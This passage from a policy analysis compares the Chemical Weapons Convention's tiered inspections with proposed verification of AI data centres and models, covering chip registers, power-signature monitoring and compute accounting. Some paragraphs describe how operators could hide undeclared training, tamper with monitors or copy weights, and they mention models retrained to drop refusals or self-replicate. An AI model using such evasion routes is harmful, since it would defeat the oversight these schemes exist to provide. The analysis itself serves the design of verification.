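Most listed chemicals have fewer legitimate uses the more dangerous they are, though phosgene is both dangerous and widely used. In AI, danger and legitimate use go together more often. A model that can plan a long research project for a drug company has skills that a weapons programme would want, and the most capable models also tend to be the most valuable. A regulator who copied the schedules faithfully would move these models to a lower tier because of their huge legitimate market, and so would regulate the most capable systems least.

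The Convention puts chemicals with wide commercial use in its less strict schedules, but under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, a model with more business customers and users is more likely to enter the stricter tier. A fault in a widely used model can do damage in many places at once, so each new customer adds to the harm it could cause. Building a second phosgene plant doesn't make the first one more dangerous in this way.

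But one of the negotiators' reasons for putting chemicals such as phosgene in a lower tier, the fear that inspectors would have too many plants to visit, doesn't apply to AI. A small number of companies make the most advanced AI models, and inspectors could examine a model without visiting its vast number of users. Strict rules for those companies could therefore coexist with almost none for their customers.

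A model's commercial value is a good reason not to ban it or cap its production the way the Convention caps Schedule 1 chemicals, but a much weaker reason not to inspect it closely. Under the Convention, the only tier with a cap also has the strictest inspections. AI rules could separate the two, letting a company sell a model without limit while requiring more testing of it than of any other.

### Is there an AI equivalent of Schedule 1?

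A Schedule 1 for AI would hold systems that are dangerous and have almost no peaceful use. General-purpose models don't qualify because they have many peaceful uses, and specialised ones often have legitimate uses too. Companies hire experts to test their networks by attacking them, so software that breaks into computers has a lawful market. A model that predicts how a virus will change could help someone make the virus more dangerous, but it could also help vaccine designers prepare for new variants.

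The most plausible candidates for a tier like Schedule 1 are altered versions of ordinary models. Someone could retrain a capable model to stop refusing requests and help with weapons, or build one that copies itself between computers without permission. Hardly anyone has an honest reason to buy such a model. Researchers might still need a few to measure what a model can do without its safeguards or to test defences against it. The Convention similarly allows small amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals for research and protection. A short list of prohibited models with licensed exceptions seems workable on paper.

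A weakness of sorting AI systems into tiers is that little separates a listed system from an unlisted one. Schedule 1 includes precursors used in the last step of making a chemical weapon, because a government that holds them nearly has the weapon. An openly published model that needs only cheap retraining is similarly close to being a listed system. If regulators applied this criterion consistently, many popular open models would fall in the strictest tier, along with everything users have built on them. By contrast, negotiators could list the Schedule 1 precursors without shutting down an industry, because those chemicals have little or no peaceful use.

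The draft treaty would place every AI system above 10^24 operations in a banned tier. Its supporters believe that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. If they are right, such a system has no real commercial value, because nobody could use it safely. That is a coherent reason to treat a valuable technology like a nerve agent, but it rests on a prediction that many AI researchers dispute. The threshold would also ban many existing models that people use every day.

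Altman and Brockman's proposal amounts to a temporary Schedule 1. Models above a limit would be prohibited until developers could show adequate safeguards, and the limit would then rise. Chemicals offer no precedent for this, since better inspections don't make sarin safer to stockpile. A temporary limit would suit AI better than a permanent list, because much of the danger comes from what people don't yet understand about the systems. But someone would have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough before each increase, and the companies best placed to judge are the ones waiting to go above the limit.

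## How inspection of AI could be graded

A tier matters only if it changes what a company has to report and what an inspector can check. Like the Convention, AI rules could specify for each tier who reports, what they report, how likely a visit is, how much notice a site gets and what inspectors may see. But inspectors would have both the models and the data centres where companies train and run them to inspect. Data centres are the easier place to start because they don't move.

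The table sketches inspection tiers for data centres. It gives each site's size in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match its computing power, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. The thresholds are illustrative, but they are based on how quickly a site of each size, running at full speed, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations.

| | Largest sites | Large sites | Mid-sized sites | Small sites |
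|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 equivalents | 100,000 or more | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Rough power draw | 100 MW or more | 10 to 100 MW | 1 to 10 MW | Under 1 MW |
| Shortest time to 10^26 operations | 12 days or less | 12 days to 4 months | 4 months to 3 years | More than 3 years |
| Declaration | Every chip, every large job and continuous meter readings | Every chip and every large job | Number of chips and main uses, once a year | None; chip makers report their sales |
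| Visits | Every site, every year | Random, weighted by size | Only to resolve a discrepancy | None |
| Notice | 48 hours | 24 hours | Five days | Not applicable |
| Access | Chips, job records, sensors and tests of models | Chips and a sample of job records | Chips | None |

### Who reports, and what they report

Few organisations would have to report. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. By comparison, 66 organisations in Britain alone declared sites making unlisted organic chemicals in 2025.

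The owner of a data centre often isn't its user. Epoch AI's data lists Oracle as the owner of the Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI as its user. A treaty could require owners to declare chips and users to declare jobs, and then compare the two declarations, as the OPCW compares the exporting and importing countries' reports of a chemical shipment. For most of the larger chemical shipments, the two reports don't match. Declarations of computing jobs should match more often, because the cloud company already bills its customer for the jobs.

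*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 tools by how close they are to use. Cloud companies' billing records and coarse power readings are ready now. Chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and about four more years to become common enough. The tools a treaty would need most are therefore the furthest from use. Ansari also notes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on companies' self-reported compute figures, without an independent technical check.

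Inspection of AI could draw on a register of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that key firms in the chip supply chain register their factories with a central verifier. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that this would involve few firms. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

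The register would be incomplete from the start, because companies have already sold millions of chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that on the order of a million would remain unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they would be enough for about ten sites at the ladder's highest threshold.

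A register also doesn't show where a chip is now. To estimate that, a trusted server can send the chip a message, which the chip signs with its secret key, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be much more than 1,000 km away. This can reveal that a chip is on the wrong continent, but not which building it is in. Chip makers could add the feature through a firmware update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). A US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026.

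### What instruments can confirm

Inspectors could check an AI cluster much as they check a chemical plant's mass balance, by comparing the operations the cluster could have performed with the jobs its users declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this compute accounting.

Suppose a cluster has 20,000 chips, which can perform about 5.2 × 10^25 operations in 30 days at top speed. A power meter shows that they were busy 90% of the time, but the declared jobs add up to only 2 × 10^25 operations. If the chips ran at top speed whenever they were busy, 2.7 × 10^25 operations are undeclared, enough for two training runs at the EU's threshold. But busy chips seldom reach top speed, because they spend time waiting for data. At 43% of top speed, the declared jobs would account for all the busy time. The check is therefore only as accurate as the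 inspector's estimate of how efficiently the jobs ran, an estimate that isn't needed when weighing phosgene. Baker and colleagues list making this estimate among the open research problems.

The nearest substitute for taking a chemical sample is to rerun part of a declared job on trusted computers and see whether the result matches. A match is good evidence that the company did the work it declared, but it does not show whether the chips did anything else.

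The same chips can do permitted and forbidden work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement that would let chips run existing models but not train large new ones. Electricity use can help distinguish the two. In large-scale training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls about once a second. Running models for customers produces a more irregular pattern.

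Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a site's main supply could detect that rhythm. In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide anything, their method detected at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Each observation lasted five minutes, so 100 sites would produce nearly 300 false alarms a day. Pooling a full day of readings allowed a stricter rate of 0.1%, or one false alarm every ten days across 100 sites. These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and nobody has yet repeated them on the supply of a real one. The meter responds to the rhythm itself, so other work with a similar cycle would also set it off.

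*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test on real hardware, though on only one chip. A sensor clamped around the chip's power cable recorded the current while the chip did its declared work, which was answering prompts and sitting idle. Software then flagged any current that looked different from this. It caught all 188 test episodes of undeclared training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

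The method fits a system built on declarations, since inspectors need recordings only of what the company says it does. But those recordings have to be complete. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor was in alarm for almost the whole idle period. The method would also be hard to scale up. If each chip at a 100,000-chip site produced false alarms at the rate Kimpson found, inspectors would face more than 11,000 an hour. They would have to monitor a random sample of chips or set a far stricter threshold for raising an alarm.

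A third kind of instrument sits on the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that captures the data entering and leaving a cluster, so that inspectors can later check it against the declared jobs. The gateway doesn't cover undeclared computing power, and neither do the power sensors. Harack and colleagues partly address this gap by noting that the world's stock of AI chips is finite, so the more of it inspectors can account for, the smaller any hidden project has to be.

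### How often to visit, and with how much notice

An annual visit would reveal little about what a data centre had been computing. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 operations in 12 days, months before the inspectors arrived. Instruments would therefore have to monitor the computing between visits. Inspectors would check that the instruments are intact and that the chips are at their registered locations.

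*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a similar division of labour. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters, and could check only randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Between visits, cameras could confirm that nobody was adding, removing or altering chips.

Inspectors can handle very large sites by checking racks at random. If someone has tampered with the monitoring on 5% of a site's racks, inspectors who check 60 at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of those racks, whether the site has 1,000 racks or 10,000. The spot check takes about the same time at either site, while counting every chip would take ten times as long at the larger one.

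The ladder gives the largest sites more notice than the merely large sites, whereas the Convention gives its higher tiers less notice. An operator can stop a job in seconds, so even a day's notice removes any chance for inspectors to see it run. This hardly matters at the largest sites, because meters there were already recording before the notice arrived. The large sites have no continuous meter readings, so inspectors there depend more on finding the chips and records undisturbed.

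The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors verify declared clusters continuously on site, which removes the need for notice. If inspectors couldn't get enough assurance, the chips would have to stay off. The draft also grades its checks by how likely a cluster is to do AI work and how sensitive it is for national security. Grading by likelihood makes sense, since a weather service's supercomputer needs less attention than an AI company's. Sensitivity is a more awkward criterion, because governments have the best reason to limit what inspectors see at military data centres, which are also where rival governments would most want them to look.

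### What a chemical-sized budget would buy

Very large data centres are few, expensive and easy to spot. In late November 2026 Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres, with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing equipment. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts and the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers find data centres using satellite images, building permits and company statements. Outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation together distinguish them from warehouses. *Methodology* also puts the cost of a site at about $38 billion a gigawatt, which implies roughly $47 billion for Colossus 2.

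In 2024 the OPCW spent 2,223 inspector-days on its 200 industry inspections. A visit to a Schedule 1 facility took about 21 inspector-days. If all the inspector-days went to visits of that length, they would cover about 107 visits a year, enough to inspect every data centre on Epoch AI's list once with eight visits left over. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumptions.

| Sites to cover | Number | Inspector-days per visit | Visits a year | How often each site gets one |
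|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 or more H100 equivalents | 34 | 21 | 107 | Three times a year |
| 100,000 or more H100 equivalents, longer visits | 34 | 100 | 22 | Every 18 months |
| All those on Epoch AI's list | 99 | 21 | 107 | Once a year |
| The list, scaled up to all AI computing power | 215 | 21 | 107 | Every two years |
| All data centres above 10 MW, as of 2023 | 335 to 1,325 | 21 | 107 | Every 3 to 12 years |

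The number of sites makes the most difference, and it is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. The figure of 215 assumes the missing sites are as big as the listed ones. The missing sites are probably smaller on average, so there may be many more of them, but relatively few would belong in the top tier. The list may also include sites that are still under construction.

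The figure of 34 comes from Epoch AI's site-by-site data from June 2026, which show 26 sites with at least 100,000 H100 equivalents by the middle of that month and eight more due to reach that size by early December. Epoch AI has since added sites to its list, so the true number is probably higher, and it will keep growing. The record for the most powerful single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and if an inspectorate never raised the threshold for its top tier, far more than 34 sites would soon be above it.

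The length of a visit is a guess. A Schedule 1 facility may be a laboratory with a 100-litre reactor, while a data centre can cover a campus. Spot checks would keep the physical inspection short, but reviewing job records might take much longer. At 100 inspector-days a visit, the budget of 2,223 inspector-days could no longer cover even the 34 biggest sites every year. The same budget would keep one inspector on duty every day of the year at only six sites.

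A mixed plan looks more sensible. Two visits a year to each of the 34 biggest sites would take about 1,400 inspector-days. The remaining 800 or so would allow about 97 shorter visits, each as long as an OPCW inspection of an "other chemical production facility" (OCPF), which makes unlisted chemicals. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which includes many that do no AI work. Even if inspectors had to cover them all, each would get a visit every 3 to 13 years, compared with every 32 years for an OCPF.

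Inspections would probably be easy to fund. At $38 billion a gigawatt, the sites on Epoch AI's list represent about $600 billion of investment. A yearly fee of 0.01% of that would raise $60 million, well above the €33.2 million that the OPCW budgeted for all its verification in 2026. It may be harder to recruit inspectors who understand these clusters, because AI companies would be eager to hire them.

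### Separate thresholds for declaring and inspecting

On the ladder, a site must declare itself at 1,000 H100 equivalents, but random visits begin only at 10,000. As with chemicals, the gap lets the inspectorate learn which sites exist without having to visit all of them. In AI, it also gives the inspectorate about 15 months' warning before a dangerous capability spreads from the largest sites to the mid-sized ones, if the computing power needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year. Inspectors will already know where the mid-sized sites are and can lower the inspection threshold without waiting for new declarations.

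Small data centres are far more numerous than large ones. In 2023, an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres were above 0.1 megawatts, which is a hundredth of the 10-megawatt threshold. Declarations from thousands of small operators could be as unreliable as the chemical trade data, and inspectors would have little way to check them. Satellite images are much less useful for sites of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below.

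Most of those thousands of sites have few or no AI chips, however, and a treaty need only cover the rest. A handful of companies own most AI chips, and each could report all its sites from a single inventory. For sites owned by others, inspectors could compare the declarations with the register of sales. This wouldn't make the lowest-tier declarations accurate, but they would be good enough to show inspectors where to look next.

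### Random selection in the lower tiers

The Convention's random inspections are affordable, but they will probably miss a single plant breaking the rules among thousands. Random checks can be much more powerful in computing, where inspectors can select individual computing jobs as well as sites. Harack and colleagues argue that testing a random sample of smaller jobs would be enough to catch a major attempt to break the rules.

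A big project needs a lot of computing wherever it happens. Suppose inspectors check a random 1% of all jobs. If a forbidden training run consists of 1,000 jobs, the chance that they check at least one is over 99.9%. If it consists of ten, the chance is about 10%. Random checks are therefore most effective when the work is spread across many jobs, while a few very big jobs would stand out in the declarations and power readings.

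An inspector who draws one-thousandth of a training run in the lottery may mistake it for an ordinary small experiment. But the parts of a run have to exchange results to produce a single model, so an inspector who can see where a job's inputs came from and where its outputs went has a good chance of finding the other parts. The lottery therefore depends on reliable network records, which the proposed gateways are meant to supply.

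AI rules that adopt the Convention's random selection of sites should leave out its national cap on inspections. Under the cap, a country with 80 eligible sites could receive at most seven visits a year, or on average one per site about every 11 years. Large AI data centres are heavily concentrated in the United States, so a cap would limit inspections most in the country with the most to inspect.

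### Access that protects secrets

An AI company can't protect its secrets just by covering equipment, as a chemical company often can. Its main secrets are its weights, data and code, which are the very things an inspector may need to test. Harack and colleagues propose a way to test them without anyone from the other side reading them:

1. While a job runs, trusted hardware produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes what the data were without revealing them.
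2. Later, the company loads the data into a neutral data centre, which the countries involved have built and secured together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier commitment, so the company can't substitute a harmless model.
4. They run the agreed tests, and only the results leave the building.

Some leading AI chips already have security features that could produce the commitments. The alternative is to install new hardware in the network. Harack and colleagues think developers could design, build and deploy such hardware in as little as several months of focused work, but say many questions about its cost and difficulty remain open. They expect a full system to take a few years.

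AI companies could fairly object that a neutral data centre would be a prime target for spies. A chemical inspector who leaks a secret may give away one process, but a leaked set of weights gives away the whole product. This risk is a strong reason to use the centre sparingly. Most of the graded inspections would consist of counting chips, reading meters and checking cameras, which don't require anyone to see weights. Only the most capable models would need testing at the centre, and inspectors could rerun a randomly chosen part of the training.

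A harder problem is that reporting only a result suits some questions better than others. It works well for whether a run used more than 10^26 operations, since the answer is yes or no. Judging whether a model could help a novice make a weapon takes experts who can try different approaches and debate their findings, and the arrangement protects less information as they see more.

Inspectors can also talk to people. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers among the most readily available checks, because they need no new technology, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Another draft treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, would place auditors permanently inside selected high-risk organisations. Auditors who know a company's projects might notice undeclared work that no power meter could identify.

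### Models that leave the building

When a chemical leaves a plant, the remaining stock no longer matches the records, but copying a model creates no such discrepancy because the original stays in place. Watching a data centre's network traffic can reduce the risk that someone moves weights improperly, but as Harack and colleagues point out, it is extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a piece of data.

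Graded inspections can do little to control a copy of a model once it leaves the inspected sites. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up 400 gigabytes, which would fit in the memory of a single server with eight H100s, far below the 1,000 at which a site must be declared. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can legally download a copy, and no inspectorate could visit every place where one might be running.

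Site inspection still limits large-scale use of a copied model. One server can answer a few users at a time, but running hundreds of thousands of copies at once, or training the model much further, takes thousands of chips. Baker and colleagues restrict their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months. Declared sites would remain the natural place to look for such activity, whether the model was home-grown, downloaded or stolen.

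When inspectors need to check a model depends on the harm it could do. If it is dangerous only when someone runs a huge number of copies, they can keep checking data centres after its release. But if a single copy could help a small group make a weapon, the check has to come before the developer releases the weights. The Convention requires governments to notify the OPCW 30 days before a Schedule 1 chemical crosses a border. A similar rule could require developers to give notice before publishing the weights of a top-tier model, so that testers can find out what it does once it has been retrained to stop refusing requests. Notice wouldn't prevent theft, and it comes too late for models that are already public.

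## Whether states and companies would accept graded inspection of AI

Every plan for inspecting data centres assumes that governments and companies will let the inspectors in. In the chemical case they did, although earlier arms control treaties had hardly touched private factories. Four conditions help to explain why:

1. Chemical weapons had limited military value for the main powers.
2. The chemical industry wanted to clear its name and keep its trade.
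3. The lighter tiers kept the burden off most companies.
4. The rules protected secrets.

### The military value of the weapons

The United States stopped making chemical agents in 1969 and authorised only limited new production in 1986. According to *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991), a report for the US arms control agency, the stockpile was obsolete and partly unusable by 1991. American law required the military to destroy it whether or not the Senate approved the Convention, so the treaty required the country to give up an arsenal it was already giving up.

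The United States also had other ways to deter an attack. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the treaty, it noted that giving up chemical retaliation meant reconsidering American assurances to countries without nuclear weapons.

Other countries' chemical weapons were a bigger concern. Ross and colleagues thought that 15 to 20 nations might have them, and Iraq had used them against Iran. Ross and colleagues also thought American and Soviet forces were more unequal in chemical warfare than in any other area. So the weapons still had military uses, but the United States stood to gain more from other countries' disarmament than it lost from its own. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which argues against the treaty, says the talks sped up after Washington gave up retaliating with chemical weapons and stopped demanding anytime, anywhere inspections.

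The Convention required governments to prove that they lacked chemical weapons, which most of them no longer wanted, but an AI treaty might limit AI systems that they want very much. No government regards its leading AI systems as obsolete. A model that writes software for a bank can also look for flaws in an opponent's networks, and the next version will probably be better at both.

Harack and colleagues think that nobody can verify rules on data-centre computing today, but that countries could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons even then, largely because of the political sensitivities.

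The condition does hold for a few kinds of AI. A model that helps amateurs make nerve agent is of little use to a state with its own weapons laboratories, and a system that nobody can control is a poor weapon for anyone. A treaty about such systems would be closer to the bargain in the Chemical Weapons Convention. However, inspectors looking for these systems would have to enter the same data centres that run valuable systems.

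### Reputation and trade

American chemical companies hadn't always supported a ban on chemical weapons. Some of them made poison gas in the First World War and then lobbied successfully against Senate approval of the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited its use. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for Congress, traces their change in position to the Vietnam War, when protests over napalm and Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their public image.

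In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of US chemical production capacity, began to support a global ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons. The industry no longer made chemical weapons, so it had no money at stake. It wanted to help write the treaty rather than live with one that others had written. It also expected good publicity for supporting a ban and very bad publicity for opposing one.

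In 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including representatives of about 95% of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum that grew out of the meeting advised the negotiators in Geneva. In June 1991 the industry associations proposed random inspections of every plant able to make chemical weapons or their precursors. The US government liked the idea at first, but had the definition of covered plants narrowed after it realised that inspectors would gain access to sensitive military sites that made or stored listed chemicals. Some developing countries also wanted fewer plants covered.

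Self-interest helps explain why the companies had asked for more inspection than governments would accept. Plants that made the listed chemicals were mostly in Western countries, so inspecting more plants would spread the burden to competitors elsewhere. The association's president, Frederick Webber, made a related argument in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the record of a hearing held nine days before the Senate voted. He said the treaty would force other nations to do what the United States was already doing.

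Trade was a further incentive, because the Convention restricts chemical sales to non-members. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that staying out could cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales. That would have been a small share of the industry's exports, which Webber put at over $60 billion. Reputation and equal treatment probably mattered at least as much.

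AI companies have some of these motives. They too would rather help write the rules and need public trust, which may be why OpenAI asked California for a stronger law after its models hacked another company. But an AI company's most dangerous model may also be its best-selling one, whereas chemical companies could support a ban on nerve agents without losing sales.

Companies also have a reason to want rules that bind their rivals. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering*, recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it couldn't show that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. His reasoning supports common rules, and according to Sofi, the Centre for the Governance of AI told Anthropic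 that it should push harder for them.

An AI treaty could copy the Convention's trade incentive by letting members sell advanced chips only to one another. Because so few companies make these chips, a country that stayed out would have trouble finding another supplier. Most governments would feel pressure to join, but the two whose membership matters most would feel much less. The United States is home to the leading chip designers, and China is developing its own chips.

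### The burden on ordinary companies

Senator Joe Biden, who supported the treaty, told the 1997 hearing that few American sites would have heavy obligations. He expected 11 facilities to come under the Schedule 1 rules, fewer than 35 under Schedule 2 and about 100 under Schedule 3. As many as 1,800 companies would have to report unlisted organic chemicals. The only report required from 90% of the roughly 2,000 companies affected would be a brief form. Webber counted about 200 facilities that would have to both report and accept inspections, or 1% of the country's roughly 20,000 chemical plants.

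Opponents focused on the treaty's effect on small businesses. Jesse Helms, the committee's chairman, said that the Chemical Manufacturers Association represented only 191 companies, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 and perhaps 8,000. The publisher Steve Forbes argued that large companies could handle the paperwork and might even welcome it as a barrier to smaller competitors.

Forbes's concern was reasonable, since the Office of Technology Assessment also expected reporting to burden small firms proportionately more. But a separate association of more than 260 chemical makers, typically small businesses, also supported the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

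Congress then reduced the burden further in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*, which exempts mixtures containing less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. Biden had told the committee a year earlier that the proposed figure for Schedule 3 was 30%, so the act exempts considerably more mixtures than that proposal would have.

Inspections turned out to be affordable. The first seven American companies inspected reported costs of $6,000 to $107,000, according to Brock (2000), in *Arms Control*, testimony from Congress's audit office. All seven handled Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals, and Brock expected inspections in the lower tiers to cost less.

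In the American chemical industry, the two strictest tiers covered fewer than 50 facilities, and most companies had light duties or none. Grading could likewise spare AI start-ups and university laboratories from heavy duties, which would remove a good deal of opposition. Consent would be harder to get from the biggest AI companies, whose biggest sites would make up the strictest tier. They could easily afford inspections, so any serious objection would be about what the inspectors might learn.

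A government has only a handful of leading AI companies to persuade, but it can't easily do without any of them. The chemical treaty could survive the opposition of a few companies out of thousands, whereas an AI treaty that one of the top five developers escaped would miss a large part of what it was meant to cover.

### Secrets, and the limits the United States kept

Negotiators used trial inspections to test whether companies' secrets could be protected. By June 1991, governments had carried out more than 40 of them at military and civilian sites in their own countries. Under a separate US-Soviet agreement, Soviet delegations visited seven American sites in about a year, including a DuPont plant in New Jersey and an Akzo plant in West Virginia. The Chemical Manufacturers Association helped draft the inspection and record-keeping procedures and, in Webber's words, put them to "live fire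 tests over and over again".

Officials at the first seven companies told Brock that they had satisfied the inspectors while keeping their secrets. One company moved barrels of unrelated chemicals into a storeroom, another covered labels on pipes, and a third kept sensitive information off control-room screens. Some wrote summaries because the raw production data would have revealed too much. Seven companies' reports about themselves are thin evidence, and the companies might not have known if a secret had been stolen. But the Office of Technology Assessment had also concluded that inspections might add only marginally to the threat of industrial espionage, because there were many other ways to steal secrets.

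The US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997 (Bowman, 2002, *Chemical Weapons Convention*). Supporters had to accept many conditions to win approval. The resolution that reached the floor had 33, and the White House and senators had already agreed on 28 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*.

General John Shalikashvili, the top U.S. military officer, called the Chemical Weapons Convention "effectively verifiable" in testimony quoted in the Congressional Record (1996), but the U.S. Senate recorded the intelligence agencies' low confidence in their ability to monitor compliance. As a condition of ratification, the Senate required the president to urgently seek a challenge inspection if there is persuasive evidence of a violation that threatens national security, with an exception to protect intelligence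 sources, but no president has ever requested such an inspection.

The United States set other limits on inspectors. In 1997 the president certified that no sample taken in the country would go to a foreign laboratory (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 105-77*), and the 1998 act made this law. The act also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. The table lists the act's main limits and how similar limits would affect AI inspection.

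| Limit in the 1998 act | Effect on chemical inspections | Likely effect on AI inspections |
|---|---|---|
| The president may refuse an inspection on national security grounds | Any site could be closed to inspectors | Military data centres, and perhaps companies that work for the military, could be closed |
| Samples may not leave the country | Only laboratories in the United States can analyse them | Model weights and training data could not go to a neutral data centre abroad |
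| An owner may withhold consent, and the government then needs a warrant | A possible delay | A possible delay, during which an operator could stop a job or delete records |
| An FBI agent accompanies every team | More protection against spying | The same |
| Companies may sue the US government over secrets that inspectors take | Some compensation for a leaked process | Claims could be enormous if weights leaked |

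The president's power to refuse inspections is the most serious, because the Convention does not let an accused country refuse a challenge inspection. Forbes had warned that if the United States insisted on search warrants, other countries would cite the precedent to keep inspectors out. A presidential veto sets a much broader precedent than a warrant requirement.

The United States was also slow to open its plants. Inspectors first visited an American industrial site in May 2000, three years after ratification. By mid-1999 they had carried out 120 inspections at commercial plants in other countries.

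AI companies have more to lose from a leak than makers of bulk chemicals, since stolen weights can give a rival the whole product, so the drug industry is a closer comparison. Brock reported that when negotiators were drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, pharmaceutical companies worried that a product sample might be enough to reveal its secrets. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because of the risk to confidential business information, and the convention still has no inspectors. An AI treaty that depended on handing over weights could easily be rejected too. One that relied mostly on counting chips and reading power meters would have better prospects.

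Trial inspections would be worth copying whatever the treaty's terms. Two governments could each open one ordinary data centre, let the other side's experts try to verify a few declared computing jobs, and find out which secrets leak. The trial would commit nobody to a treaty, and it would give companies evidence about what inspectors could learn, rather than assurances.

### Where governments and companies stood in late 2026

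In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

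This shows that the US government can get access to a company's models when it wants to, and can keep them off the market. It is weaker evidence that the government would accept checks by anyone else. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Without that information, other governments can't take much reassurance from the tests.

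China has also emphasised domestic rules, which its own officials would enforce. On 3 November its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site 凤凰网 reported.

A few weeks later, on 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for common limits on AI capability. On 4 December Kaplan, replying for Anthropic, disputed OpenAI's suggested measure but offered to collaborate. These offers go further than anything the two governments have said about shared limits, but OpenAI didn't say who would check compliance. Anthropic's record on outside review is mixed, since it let METR assess its research and then redacted much of the evidence.

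No international body can currently fill the gap. The OPCW has studied how AI affects chemical weapons, but as Sofi points out, it can't compel a private company to submit its model tests for review. Sofi would require AI companies to give their test results on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to an outside expert body. This is a modest requirement by the Convention's standards, because outsiders would see documents but not enter the companies' buildings.

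Domestic rules could still make a treaty easier to reach. Webber's case for the Convention was that American companies already met its standards and foreign ones didn't. If the United States and China both regulate their own AI developers, companies in each country will have the same reason to want the other country's companies inspected.

### What the Uppsala comparison adds

The history of one treaty can't show whether danger or politics usually determines how much inspection states accept. Wan and colleagues tried to find out by comparing 31 arms control agreements. They gave each a score from 0 to 100 for "verification intensity", based on six variables:

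| Variable | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | How many kinds of check the agreement has | 2.0 |
| Access depth | How much inspectors may see | 2.0 |
| Trigger automaticity | Whether inspections happen automatically, or a state can delay or reject them | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Inspector independence | Whether a third party or the members themselves inspect | Lower |
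| National technical means | Provisions on a state's own monitoring, such as satellites | Lower |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher on average than agreements on low-risk ones. Wan and colleagues report scores from 13.82 for the Seabed Treaty, which keeps nuclear weapons off the ocean floor, to 58.69 for START I, a US-Soviet treaty on nuclear arms. The 13.97-point difference is just under a third of that range.

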